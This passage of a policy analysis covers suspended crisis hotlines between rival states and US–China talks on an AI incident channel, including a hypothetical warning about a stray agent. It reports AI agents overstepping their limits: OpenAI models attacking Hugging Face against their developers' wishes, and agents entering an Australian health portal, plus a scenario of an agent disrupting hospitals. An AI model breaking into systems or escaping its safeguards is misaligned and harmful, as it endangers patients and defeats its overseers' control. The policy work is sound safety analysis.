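The channel between the two countries' military directors may have survived because it is politically easy to keep. Two generals can talk about when to stop firing without either government having to admit that it is negotiating. The Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, said on 12 May that any talks with Pakistan would be only about terrorism and the part of Kashmir that Pakistan controls, yet the directors spoke the same day.

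India also warned Pakistan of coming floods in August 2025, after suspending the Indus Waters Treaty, which covered such warnings. It sent the alert through its embassy instead of the treaty's commission. People downstream got some notice, though Pakistan complained about the change of route. Russia similarly kept announcing missile launches after suspending New START, but India had to improvise because, unlike Russia's launch notices, its flood warnings weren't covered by a separate agreement.

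### What suspension bought and what it risked

The governments that suspended crisis channels in these cases got very little of what they had asked for. Washington kept selling arms to Taiwan and flying patrols near China, and it did not lift the sanctions on Li. South Korea did not reopen Kaesong or call off its exercises. North Korea's one apparent success was the South's law banning leaflets, but the North had threatened several things at once, and the government in Seoul already favoured such a ban.

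This count probably understates how often threats work, because a successful threat never has to be carried out. If an American official ever cancelled a visit to Taiwan to protect the military talks, historians may not find out for decades. The leaflet case also suggests an undercount, since Seoul promised the law before Pyongyang had cut any channel. But the record is fairly good evidence that once a government has closed a channel, keeping it closed rarely wins the concession. This weakness in the threatener's position also appeared in the leverage model.

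Governments may also have suspended channels for reasons other than winning a concession. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, Chinese leaders had to show their public and military that they would respond, and cancelling a meeting is one of the safer ways to show anger. But Beijing also held military exercises around Taiwan, so it had more forces in the strait and fewer conversations with the Americans at the same time. Had the cancellation replaced the exercises, it might even have reduced the danger.

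The risk is harder to measure. None of these suspensions caused a war, and the two near misses of 2023 that Campbell described might have happened even with every channel open. The closest thing to a direct harm was one man's death in 2020. But the absence of a disaster in these cases is weak evidence that suspending channels is safe.

### Lines that are cut and lines that ring

When a government openly closes a channel, its rival at least knows that the channel is unavailable. After North Korea cut the lines in 2020, officers in Seoul knew they would have to use the United Nations Command. An unanswered call is much easier to misread, because the caller has to guess the reason. The Pentagon also had little warning that Chinese officers would ignore its calls during one week in August 2022.

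Negotiators can write a clause that forbids either government from closing a channel over an unrelated dispute. It might protect arrangements like the three dialogues China cancelled in 2022, since China had to announce the cancellation and, under the clause, would have had to admit a breach. The clause could not have made Wei talk to Austin in 2023, because China had not closed the line. An agreement that obliged a minister to take every call would be impossible to enforce and probably unwise, since he may need time to find out what has happened.

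The design of a channel can narrow this gap a little. When the Korean lines are working, officials test them with routine calls every morning and afternoon, so Seoul learns of a suspension within hours rather than in the middle of an emergency. But the North can also signal displeasure just by missing the 9 a.m. call. The US–China defence line, by contrast, went largely unused in its early years, so neither side got much practice with it or learned much about whether the other would answer.

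A written notification requires less of the recipient than a conversation does. A duty officer can receive it without deciding anything, and a minister who refuses to speak to his counterpart can still read it. In 2023, it would have delivered Austin's explanation to Beijing, though it would not have given him the conversation he wanted.

| Case | Cut or refused | Still open | Demand | Obtained | How contact resumed |
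|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China, August 2022 | Three military dialogues | Hotlines, unanswered that week | None stated | No clear gain | Summit, November 2023 |
| US–China, February 2023 | Call between ministers | Embassies | None | Nothing | Same summit |
| US–China, May 2023 | Meeting with Li | Conferences, diplomats | Lift sanctions on Li | Nothing | Li's removal, then the summit |
| US–China, July 2024 | Arms-control talks | Most military channels | Respect for "core interests" | Arms sales continued | Promise of nuclear talks, November 2026 |
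| Koreas, February 2016 | Government and military lines | Megaphone at Panmunjom | None stated | Kaesong stayed shut | Before the Olympics, January 2018 |
| Koreas, June 2020 | Lines and liaison office | UN Command phone, leaders' letters | End to leaflets | Law, struck down in 2023 | Leaders' letters, July 2021 |
| Koreas, August 2021 | The same lines | UN Command phone | End to exercises | Nothing | Kim's offer, October 2021 |
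| Koreas, April 2023 | The same lines | UN Command phone | None stated | Nothing | Still silent in June 2025 |
| India–Pakistan, April–May 2025 | Attachés, land crossing, water treaty | Army hotline | End to support for militants | No clear gain | Ceasefire call, 10 May; political talks still frozen |

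## US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

When Beijing has suspended contact with Washington, the reason has usually been Taiwan. The dispute most likely to disrupt contact on AI is over advanced chips, because China wants the United States to loosen its export controls. Chinese officials raised the controls at the first official talks on AI in May 2024. In September 2026 American officials kept them off the agenda, and the two governments agreed to create an incident channel. About seven weeks later Washington tightened the controls.

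### The meeting in Geneva

Biden and Xi authorized the first talks at their California summit in November 2023, where they also restored military contact. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel for AI. The Americans sent a large delegation to Geneva the following May and had high hopes for the meeting. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical. The Chinese officials soon turned to export controls, which Beijing regarded as another effort to hold China back.

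In their Brookings article, MacCarthy and Schonander attribute the failure to mismatched delegations, with American technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, which seems to describe the same talks, reports more mixed delegations. The National Security Council and the State Department, neither of them a technical body, led the American side, though senior officials who worked on AI safety took part. China's science ministry, industry ministry and internet regulator had a supporting role.

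The two sides may have differed more in purpose than in expertise. Geopolitechs suggests that Washington wanted specialized talks on risk, while Beijing saw the talks as one pillar of the wider relationship, similar to the two countries' climate dialogues. The climate precedent is not very reassuring, since China suspended that cooperation in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

If the wrong people were in the room, the governments could send others, but if Beijing mainly wanted chips, a Chinese engineer would have raised them too. Sullivan leaned towards the second explanation, telling the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". The explanations could both be right, because officials responsible for the whole relationship had good reason to bring up its biggest technology dispute. The public accounts come largely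 from Americans, who had a motive to blame the other delegation.

The Geneva talks were a poor start for separating crisis communication from arms-control negotiations. If the two sides had any understanding that chips were off the agenda, it did not hold. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that the two governments held no further official dialogue on AI for more than two years.

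### A statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi still reached one agreement. In Peru in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Under this agreement, a military could use AI to sort radar data or relay orders, as long as a person decides whether to launch. The commitment is therefore much narrower than a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes it.

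Xi agreed to the nuclear statement four months after China put off arms-control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan, which is some evidence that Beijing can separate AI risks from other disputes. But the statement committed China to very little. It did not require China to admit inspectors, change its forces or answer a hotline, and it set up no continuing activity that China could later suspend.

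Sullivan called the statement "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two countries could do something together on AI, but it did not create a channel. He says he urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they did not seem particularly interested.

### How AI became part of the trade talks

Interest revived in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about the model in both capitals had led to quiet discussions of an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. A senior American official said the White House wanted a channel like those it already had with China in other fields, but had not decided how formal to make it.

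Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said at the time that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. The administration was still willing to explore a channel. Advocates of separation would predict roughly this, since a channel would not require Washington to limit anything.

Besides giving Beijing a reason to discuss AI accidents, Mythos made chips more valuable to China and so gave Beijing another reason to ask for them. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, said many Chinese technologists were impressed by the model "to the point of despair". Leaders of China's top AI laboratories had complained about their shortage of computing power, and some had said they might never catch up with the Americans.

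Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced the agreement but did not name the officials who would run the dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described two working channels with Washington at the time, one for diplomats and one for the economic and trade teams.

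Science officials could also have led the discussions. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina shortly before the September talks. But the trade teams, led by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, handled the main discussions.

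US and Chinese officials met on Sunday 20 September 2026 at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent suggested that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He presented the idea as a communication channel, not a treaty. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded. Chinese officials did not say that day whether they accepted the proposal, though their trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, called the talks "not bad".

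The proposal for an incident channel contained no request for anything in return, but it came up in a meeting where the two governments had other issues to bargain over. Their tariff truce and China's suspension of its export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that American industry needs, were both due to end on 10 November. By the end of that week the governments had extended the truce by two months and agreed on recommendations for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Neither side has said that China received anything for accepting the channel, but outsiders cannot rule it out because the same negotiators settled all these matters in the same few days.

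### The texts of 25 and 26 September

The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on Friday 25 September, as Xi's state visit ended. China's cabinet, the State Council, published its version the next day. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American passage on AI, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents it alongside the Chinese passage, which matches it almost sentence for sentence.

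| Subject | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish it | The same |

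The different names reflect Trump's dislike of the word "artificial", which he thinks makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and the State Council kept writing "AI". Since Trump means AI in general, the name probably does not change what the channel covers. The missing definition of an "incident" is a bigger problem. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of event would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

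Both versions list the dialogue and the incident channel separately, and neither government made one depend on the other. China could therefore leave the dialogue without breaking its promise to set up the channel. It could also stay in the dialogue indefinitely without setting up the channel, because neither version gives a date for doing so.

The agreement is also separate from arms control. The White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), also covers Chinese purchases of American coal and the loan of two giant pandas to a zoo in Atlanta. It says Trump "advocated for trilateral arms control negotiations" with Russia and China, but this wording does not indicate that Xi agreed. Beijing thus accepted an AI channel without accepting weapons talks, and Washington did not insist on both. The two governments also kept the AI channel separate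 from the memorandum on military crisis communication, which they promised at the same summit to speed up, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

Separation from trade is much less clear. On 24 September, the day before the White House published its fact sheet, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of talks under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*. On 28 September the ministry added that He and Bessent would establish the dialogue under the same mechanism. It counted the consensus on AI, including the incident channel, among the results of the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The AI passage in the White House fact sheet does not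 mention the trade mechanism.

The trade teams may simply have happened to negotiate an AI arrangement that will continue independently of the trade talks, or the dialogue may be a branch of those talks and could stop when they do. The Chinese ministry's statements favour the second reading for the dialogue, but they do not show who will operate the incident channel.

### New chip rules before Shenzhen

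On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, to advance the AI dialogue. He wanted the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. He said they had agreed to establish the incident channel, which suggests it was not yet running.

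Six days later, the US Commerce Department issued new chip restrictions. Chinese companies that cannot buy an advanced chip can sometimes rent time on one in a data centre abroad, and the new rules restricted this remote access. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not find a solution.

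Trump arrived in Shenzhen on 18 November and held talks with Xi the next day. Xi asked for more coordination to guard against the dangers of AI and to make sure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Beijing was therefore still willing to discuss AI despite the chip rules, whereas in Geneva its officials had effectively responded to chip rules by dropping the subject.

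This is limited evidence, because China did not yet have a working channel to suspend. Beijing also had a much stronger way to retaliate than threatening the AI channel. It could let its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire later in November, and losing those minerals would immediately hurt American manufacturers.

Xi had political reasons for patience as well. The Straits Times reported that officials in Beijing believed divisions inside the Trump administration had produced the latest restrictions, so they wanted to keep the president on their side. China's commitment to the dialogue is therefore hard to distinguish from its interest in keeping Trump's support. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but a channel for handling accidents needs to work under their successors too.

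Beijing may also value chips differently than it did in 2024. Bessent said after Shenzhen that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced model it could buy with a licence, because it was trying to develop its own. If he is right, selling more H200s would give Washington little leverage in the AI talks. But China's objections to the new rules suggest that access to better chips, including rented ones, would still give Washington leverage.

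### An understanding without a text

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The September announcements had not covered this. Bessent called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

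He described it in several ways that differ in scope. He first spoke of "any military decisions" that AI makes, then of forbidding AI to be autonomous in "major military actions", and later said that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing where to fly, while the last might cover only the decision to start an attack and leave everything after that to machines. A person can also be "involved" just by switching a weapon on and looking at the results hours later.

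The United States had not published an account of the meeting by 20 November, when The Straits Times reported on it. In the Chinese account that Global Times carried, Xi spoke about human control of AI in general and did not mention military decisions. Without a shared text, officers on either side would find it hard to show that the other side's weapon had broken the understanding.

The 2024 statement covered one kind of weapon and one decision, and both leaders affirmed it, yet their officials needed more than a year to agree on it. A pledge covering every military use of AI would be far more ambitious, so it seems unlikely that the two governments agreed on one in an afternoon, though the presidents may have agreed on the general idea and left the details to others.

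Bessent tried to protect the understanding from the rest of the US–China relationship. He said that competition in AI would not affect it, and in the same interview he argued that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The American side, at least, was keeping the understanding separate from the competition, but this is easy while neither military has yet had to change what it does.

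### Did the November exchange take place?

It is unclear what the White House meant by the promised exchange. The Korea Times guessed in September that it meant the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent's speech of 10 November is consistent with this. The reports of the summit say that Trump and Xi discussed AI but do not mention a separate session of the dialogue.

If the presidents' conversation counted, the two governments met their deadline without their experts having to compare anything. They could still have held a separate session before the end of the month, the deadline in the commerce ministry's version. The distinction matters because presidents can endorse a channel in a few minutes, but other people have to agree on message formats and find out who answers at night.

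The September exchange was not much more technical, since it took place within four days of talks on tariffs and investment. It was not the standing dialogue that Godek and Elmgren had proposed.

### How separate is the arrangement?

The agenda is the most separate part. On paper, Greer's exclusion of chip controls would have kept the Geneva discussion from turning to them. It also lets Washington tighten the controls, as it did in November, without first having to justify the change in the AI dialogue. But the exclusion is an American description of the talks, and China has not publicly endorsed it. The dialogue's official purpose also includes the "benefits" of AI. A Chinese delegate could reasonably argue that nobody can share those benefits without access to computing power, which would bring the conversation back to chips.

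The channel does not depend on a larger treaty, so it cannot end because a treaty expires or fails in the Senate. It also has no agreement of its own. Unlike the 1963 hotline memorandum, the September 2026 announcements do not oblige either government to deliver messages promptly, and an official who ignored an AI warning would not be violating them.

He Lifeng and Bessent lead both the trade talks and the AI dialogue, so the two are hardly separate in staffing. China's commerce ministry announced the dialogue in September and threatened countermeasures over chips in November. The Straits Times reports that the Treasury, which Bessent runs, and the State Department helped draft the new American restrictions, the rules Beijing most resents. Schelling's remedy for extortion was to give each dispute to a different agent, but Washington and Beijing have each given trade and AI to the same official.

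Choosing trade officials has some merit. They meet often because the tariff truce requires it, and they have direct access to their presidents. They also made more progress in a week than the Geneva delegations did, although they had no more technical expertise. This weakens the idea that mismatched expertise was the main problem in 2024. Mythos, the summer's incidents and pressure from both leaders probably mattered more than who negotiated. Trade officials would still be a poor choice for relaying warnings, because a message about a runaway agent could arrive during an argument about tariffs.

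The incident channel's first serious test may come over trade. Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will have to deal with the unfinished tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. AsiaOne's report mentions no plans to discuss AI there. The truce expires on 10 January, soon after the start of a new Congress in which Democrats intend to press for stricter chip controls. If the trade consultations break down, the AI dialogue could stop because the people who run it are no longer meeting. The incident channel would be more likely to survive if it had its own staff by then.

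## Separating AI incident warnings from talks on AI limits

Whoever runs the US–China incident channel will have to decide what a warning should include. Most American proposals borrow from Cold War notifications, but that model only partly fits AI, because it is hard to write a useful report on a misbehaving AI agent without revealing what the agent can do.

### How an AI incident differs from a missile launch

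A launch notice under the 1988 agreement reveals little. The other side already knows that the missiles exist, and its satellites would probably see the launch anyway. The notice mainly adds that the launch is a test.

A government that receives a warning about an AI incident may also learn what the sender country's AI models can do. In July 2026 Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for others to download, reported a cyberattack. According to Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, OpenAI disclosed days later that two of its own models were responsible, one of them unreleased. If the victim had been Chinese, Beijing would have learned from an honest American warning that OpenAI had an unreleased model that could break into a company's systems against its developers' wishes.

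Launch notices also concern events that a government has planned. The 1971 accidents agreement is a closer match because it covers unexplained events, but the weapons belong to the two governments. AI systems mostly belong to companies, so Shoker and colleagues expected that many confidence-building measures would have to involve people outside government. Even the company may be slow to learn that its system caused an incident. Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI named its models as the cause. In the Australian case, OpenAI took about two months to notice that its agents had got into a government health data portal, and the US government could not have warned anyone in the meantime.

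Existing reporting laws would do little to shorten these delays. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, mostly require a report only after somebody is harmed. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) must be reported only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The EU requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no deadline, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). That survey counted 45 relevant provisions in Australia, only two of which dealt with reporting serious incidents.

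American companies have promised more internal monitoring. On 3 December, signatories of an AI accord with the White House agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also announce a process for controls to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The listed commitments do not include a duty to tell the government when those controls fail.

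An AI agent is also harder to trace than a missile. Satellites can see where a missile took off, whereas an agent can work through servers in several countries, and anyone can run a model that its developer has released for download. Even in the Hugging Face incident, which was between two American companies, the defence drew on an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought it "unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other" that an agent in its infrastructure was not part of a deliberate attack. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes different responses to accidents and hostile acts but does not explain how to tell them apart during an incident.

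A launch notice does not normally require anyone to cancel anything. But when an AI agent is still inside someone's network, the victim wants it stopped. Stopping the agent restricts an AI system, even if only for an hour, and the two governments may then disagree about how long the restriction should last.

For now, AI warnings may also go mostly from Washington to Beijing. An American company that runs its models on its own servers can search its records for signs of trouble. Some Chinese companies do the same, but many release their models for anyone to download, so outsiders can run copies that the developer never sees. Bessent complained in November that Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. If outsiders were running downloaded copies, Beijing might truthfully reply that the developers had nothing to report. Washington would then disclose more than it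 received, giving it a reason to keep its warnings short or ask for something in return.

### What the proposals would have governments send

In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) leaves open whether the two countries should build a new hotline or agree to discuss AI incidents on existing ones. One of his examples suits an existing military line. If an American drone lost contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, the US military would want to tell Chinese officers that nobody had ordered its actions, because they might otherwise shoot at it.

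The existing lines are less suitable for a runaway civilian AI system. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh point out in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the defence link requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call and that existing channels lack people who can judge what an AI incident means. Calls on the hotline between the two capitals also went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the aircraft collision of 2001.

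Ruhl would copy the 1971 accidents agreement for the legal text. He thinks this would let the two governments start without immediately touching on export controls. But he also suggests clauses on giving notice of major AI training runs and of new military systems that use AI, and he compares these to the missile-launch warnings in the 1971 agreement. The comparison is weak for training runs, since a launch notice covers one flight, while a rival notified of a training run learns that a stronger model may be coming. Notice of a training run also does not explain any accident. In the staged plan by Scher and colleagues, governments disclose their large training runs as part of preparing for binding limits. Ruhl's agreement could therefore begin as a channel for accidents and come to include the first part of an arms-control declaration.

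Elmgren and Koh, of the think tank IAPS, wrote their provisional recommendations after the May 2026 summit. They want a voluntary channel between the two countries, with no enforceable commitments, that carries only technical information about incidents. Officials would use it regularly for non-emergency exchanges so that it works in an emergency. They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". This definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less reliable.

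The channel would also exclude clearly hostile attacks attributed to a state, leaving them to other mechanisms. This boundary is sensible, but nobody may know in the first few hours which side of it an incident falls on. Elmgren and Koh exclude only the clear cases, so a doubtful one could still go through the channel, and probably should, since that is when a warning is most useful. They also say the channel is not a venue for attribution, yet a government that reports an accident by one of its own companies is making a claim about attribution. One workable reading is that the sender may report what it knows about systems in its own country, while neither side uses the channel to argue about blame.

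They recognize that China might ask for concessions in exchange for taking part. Their main safeguard is that both governments should see roughly the same danger, which would give neither much reason to hold up the channel. As evidence that this may be happening, they cite Xi's recent attention to "technological loss of control" and China's 2025 emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The plan suggests that Beijing takes such incidents seriously at home, but it is weaker evidence that Beijing wants to hear about them from Washington.

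The experts who spoke to VOA were more concerned with what has to happen inside each country. Triolo would put domestic reporting duties before any agreement on a threshold. Elmgren and Koh agree that neither country's reporting system is well developed, but they would set up the channel now because waiting for those systems might take too long. Setting up the channel first is probably right, because a government can pass on what companies report voluntarily, as long as the other side understands that silence does not mean nothing has happened.

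The threshold for reporting is harder to settle. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Harm is a simple test, but waiting for it delays the warning. Gomez and colleagues argue for reporting some events before anyone has confirmed harm, if there is little time to act, severe and irreversible damage is likely, and no one party can see both the danger and its effects. For example, a company might see its agent misbehaving while a hospital abroad knows only that its computers have failed.

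The framework would immediately escalate certain events, including a developer's loss of control over an AI system, regardless of how much harm they have caused so far. But in a test on ten incidents, the one involving a misaligned autonomous agent was rated only an "alert", the middle level. Two governments could therefore agree on the words "loss of control" and still disagree about whether a particular case qualified. The framework also follows existing law in excluding military incidents, which may matter most between Washington and Beijing.

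### Three notices about one hospital network

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that looks for weaknesses in its customers' networks. At eight o'clock one Saturday evening, Beijing time, the agent strays into a network that serves four hospitals in a Chinese city. Laboratory results stop arriving, surgeons postpone operations, and ambulances take patients elsewhere. Within three hours, Chinese engineers trace some of the traffic to a data centre in Virginia. The company notices after nine hours and calls Washington, where officials take another three to check the facts. This response is much faster than OpenAI's was in Australia.

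By eight on Sunday morning the US government is ready to write. It could send a bare warning:

> Since about 20:00 on Saturday, an AI system belonging to a US company has been active in hospital computers in your country. No part of the US government ordered this. The company will shut the system down by 09:00. We will send another message by 12:00.

It could add technical indicators to help the hospitals defend themselves:

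> The system connects from the following addresses and leaves the following traces. Disconnect any machine that shows them. The maker of the affected software has a description of the flaw and is preparing a fix.

Or it could also give a full account of the model:

> The system is an unreleased model named [name]. The company had given it the task of [task]. Its safeguards failed because [reasons]. In earlier tests, it succeeded at [kinds of attack]. The company is running [number] copies on [amount] of computing power.

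| Notice | What the sender protects | What the sender gives away | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare warning | The company's name, the model and how the agent got in | That an American agent can do this unprompted, and an admission of responsibility | Hold back from retaliation and check whether the activity stops at 09:00 |
| Technical indicators | The model, its training and its test results | A software flaw that others may not yet have fixed | Find and disconnect the affected machines |
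| Full account | Very little, apart from the weights themselves | The model's abilities, its failed safeguards and the company's computing power | Judge the explanation and look for the same fault in its own agents |

Beijing can check whether the activity stops at the promised time. If it ends at nine, someone in the United States evidently controls the agent. A government that had ordered the attack could also end it on time, so stopping then supports the explanation without proving it.

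The technical indicators would help the hospitals most, but sharing them carries a risk that the bare warning does not. American hospitals may use the same software, and Chinese intelligence could use the indicators to exploit the flaw before the maker has fixed it. Telling the maker first reduces that risk but makes the Chinese hospitals wait. The indicators may also reveal something about the model. If the flaw was previously unknown, Chinese analysts can infer that the agent found it by itself.

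The full account combines kinds of information that the industry already keeps apart. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, separates threat indicators, model vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities in its slides *information sharing incident reporting and incident response frontier ai risks*, hosted on the website of NIST, the US standards agency. The bare warning and the indicators need only the first category. An explanation of why the safeguards failed belongs in the second and might help someone bypass the safeguards of other American models.

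Shoker and colleagues hoped that countries could share safety research while keeping performance research to themselves. This is harder after an incident, because explaining how an agent got past its safeguards also reveals what it can do. Washington would do best to send the bare warning at once, follow it with the indicators as soon as the software maker has been told, and keep the full account off the channel.

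### When a warning becomes a negotiation

On Monday, Chinese officials reply by asking whether the agent left anything behind and whether other copies are still active in Chinese networks. Washington should answer both questions over the channel, because the hospitals need the answers to recover. The officials then ask the company to keep the model switched off until it can show that this will not happen again, and to let Chinese engineers test the model.

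By then the two sides are negotiating over AI capabilities. A promise to keep a model switched off limits what an American company may deploy, and tests by Chinese engineers resemble the inspections that held up the test ban. If Washington offered to agree if China opened its own models to testing, the two sides would be bargaining over terms. A request for information also becomes part of a capability negotiation when the recipient of the warning wants the information only to find out how powerful the model is.

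Shutdowns are the least clear case. The company may have good reason to stop every copy of the model for a few days, in hospitals and elsewhere, while it looks for the fault. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* distinguishes containment measures that work like a circuit breaker from escalatory ones, but acknowledges that the distinction needs more work. For the channel, a useful test is who decides when the shutdown ends. It is part of the emergency response if the company or its own government decides, but if it lasts until Beijing is satisfied, it is a limit that one country has placed on the other's AI.

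Keeping warnings separate from talks on limits affects whether anyone sends a warning at all. A government that could use incidents to halt its rival's best model would have a reason to look for incidents and exaggerate them. A company that expected every report to lead to a shutdown demand would have a reason to wait until it was sure, and by then the incident might have kept hospitals offline for days. Gomez and colleagues mention that international aviation rules require investigators to look into near misses under a no-blame principle. An AI channel could have a similar rule that neither side will answer a warning with a demand over the same line.

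The Chinese officials still have a reasonable grievance. If the agent came back a month later, a second timely warning would be little comfort to the patients. Missile tests do not raise this problem, because a state can give notice of a launch without promising never to launch again. Washington can help by announcing what it or the company will change, without making that conditional on anything from China. But Beijing will also want a place to raise its question.

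### Design choices and their costs

The September 2026 agreement still leaves room for choice on all four dimensions of separation, since the two governments have published no operating rules.

The two governments could sign a short agreement with a continuation clause. The clause would keep the channel working whatever happened to the AI dialogue, the tariff truce or any other dispute, and would let a government leave only after a year's written notice. Elmgren and Koh want formal recognition with "provisions for renewal". This could cause trouble if the channel lapses unless both sides renew it, because either side could ask for something in return at each renewal date. With automatic renewal, the two sides could review the arrangement without that deadline.

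A continuation clause would not make either government answer, and both would give up a relatively safe way to show anger. It might also take months to negotiate. So far the two leaders have preferred less formal methods. For instance, their November understanding on human control of military AI appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

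Separate staff would run the channel instead of the officials who negotiate over tariffs. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the US State Department could run the American end with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that already tests models for the main American developers. They also imagine an AI risk-reduction centre with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI. China's foreign ministry could run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's lead AI regulator. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because they think a political dispute is more likely to disrupt military channels.

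Technical officials would understand the messages better than Bessent's trade team, but they would have less access to their presidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or infrastructure of similar importance, should reach both leaders quickly. A civilian desk would therefore need a tested way to pass messages to the president. It would also need one to reach the military, because a civilian official cannot tell a ship's captain not to fire on a stray drone. Godek and Elmgren would adapt the existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world. This makes sense, but someone would have to decide within minutes which line to use.

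The agenda could be a closed list of what officials may send. It might cover the time and place of an incident, the systems affected, whether the sender's government ordered it, how to remove the agent, and when the next message will come. The list would exclude export controls, access to models and requests for lasting restrictions. A general reason for this comes from the Quincy Institute's crisis manual, which recommends dividing large disputes into smaller, more manageable ones. There is some sign that officials are thinking this way. In October, Choi's *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의* relayed a South China Morning Post report whose sources described responding to AI incidents and expanding economic cooperation on AI as separate tasks.

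A closed list will go out of date, perhaps within a year. Ruhl warns that measures designed around present capabilities may be relevant for only a few months. The two governments could let technical staff update the list every six months, but each update would be a chance to add something political. A short list also leaves out things a victim badly wants to know, including whether the same model is about to go on sale.

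Scheduled tests would help keep the channel open. Staff could exchange an automatic message every day and a practice incident every few months. A practice incident involving a hospital would quickly show whether officials in Beijing and Washington mean the same thing when they write that an agent is "contained". But either government can skip a test to show displeasure, as on the Korean lines. Automatic acknowledgements would reduce this risk, because someone would have to switch them off deliberately. Realistic exercises would also reveal how quickly each side can respond, which both may prefer to hide.

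A rule for referring larger questions elsewhere would cover the Chinese request to keep the model switched off. The American duty officer would acknowledge the request, say that the channel cannot settle it, and send it to a named office that must reply within, say, ten days. Neither side would hold back further warnings while the request was pending. The rule spares a junior official from improvising an answer about the future of an American company's product. Its weakness is that the other talks may have stopped. If the AI dialogue collapsed over chips, the office would have nobody to discuss the request with, and Beijing might conclude that the referral was a polite refusal.

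### The case for a deliberate bridge

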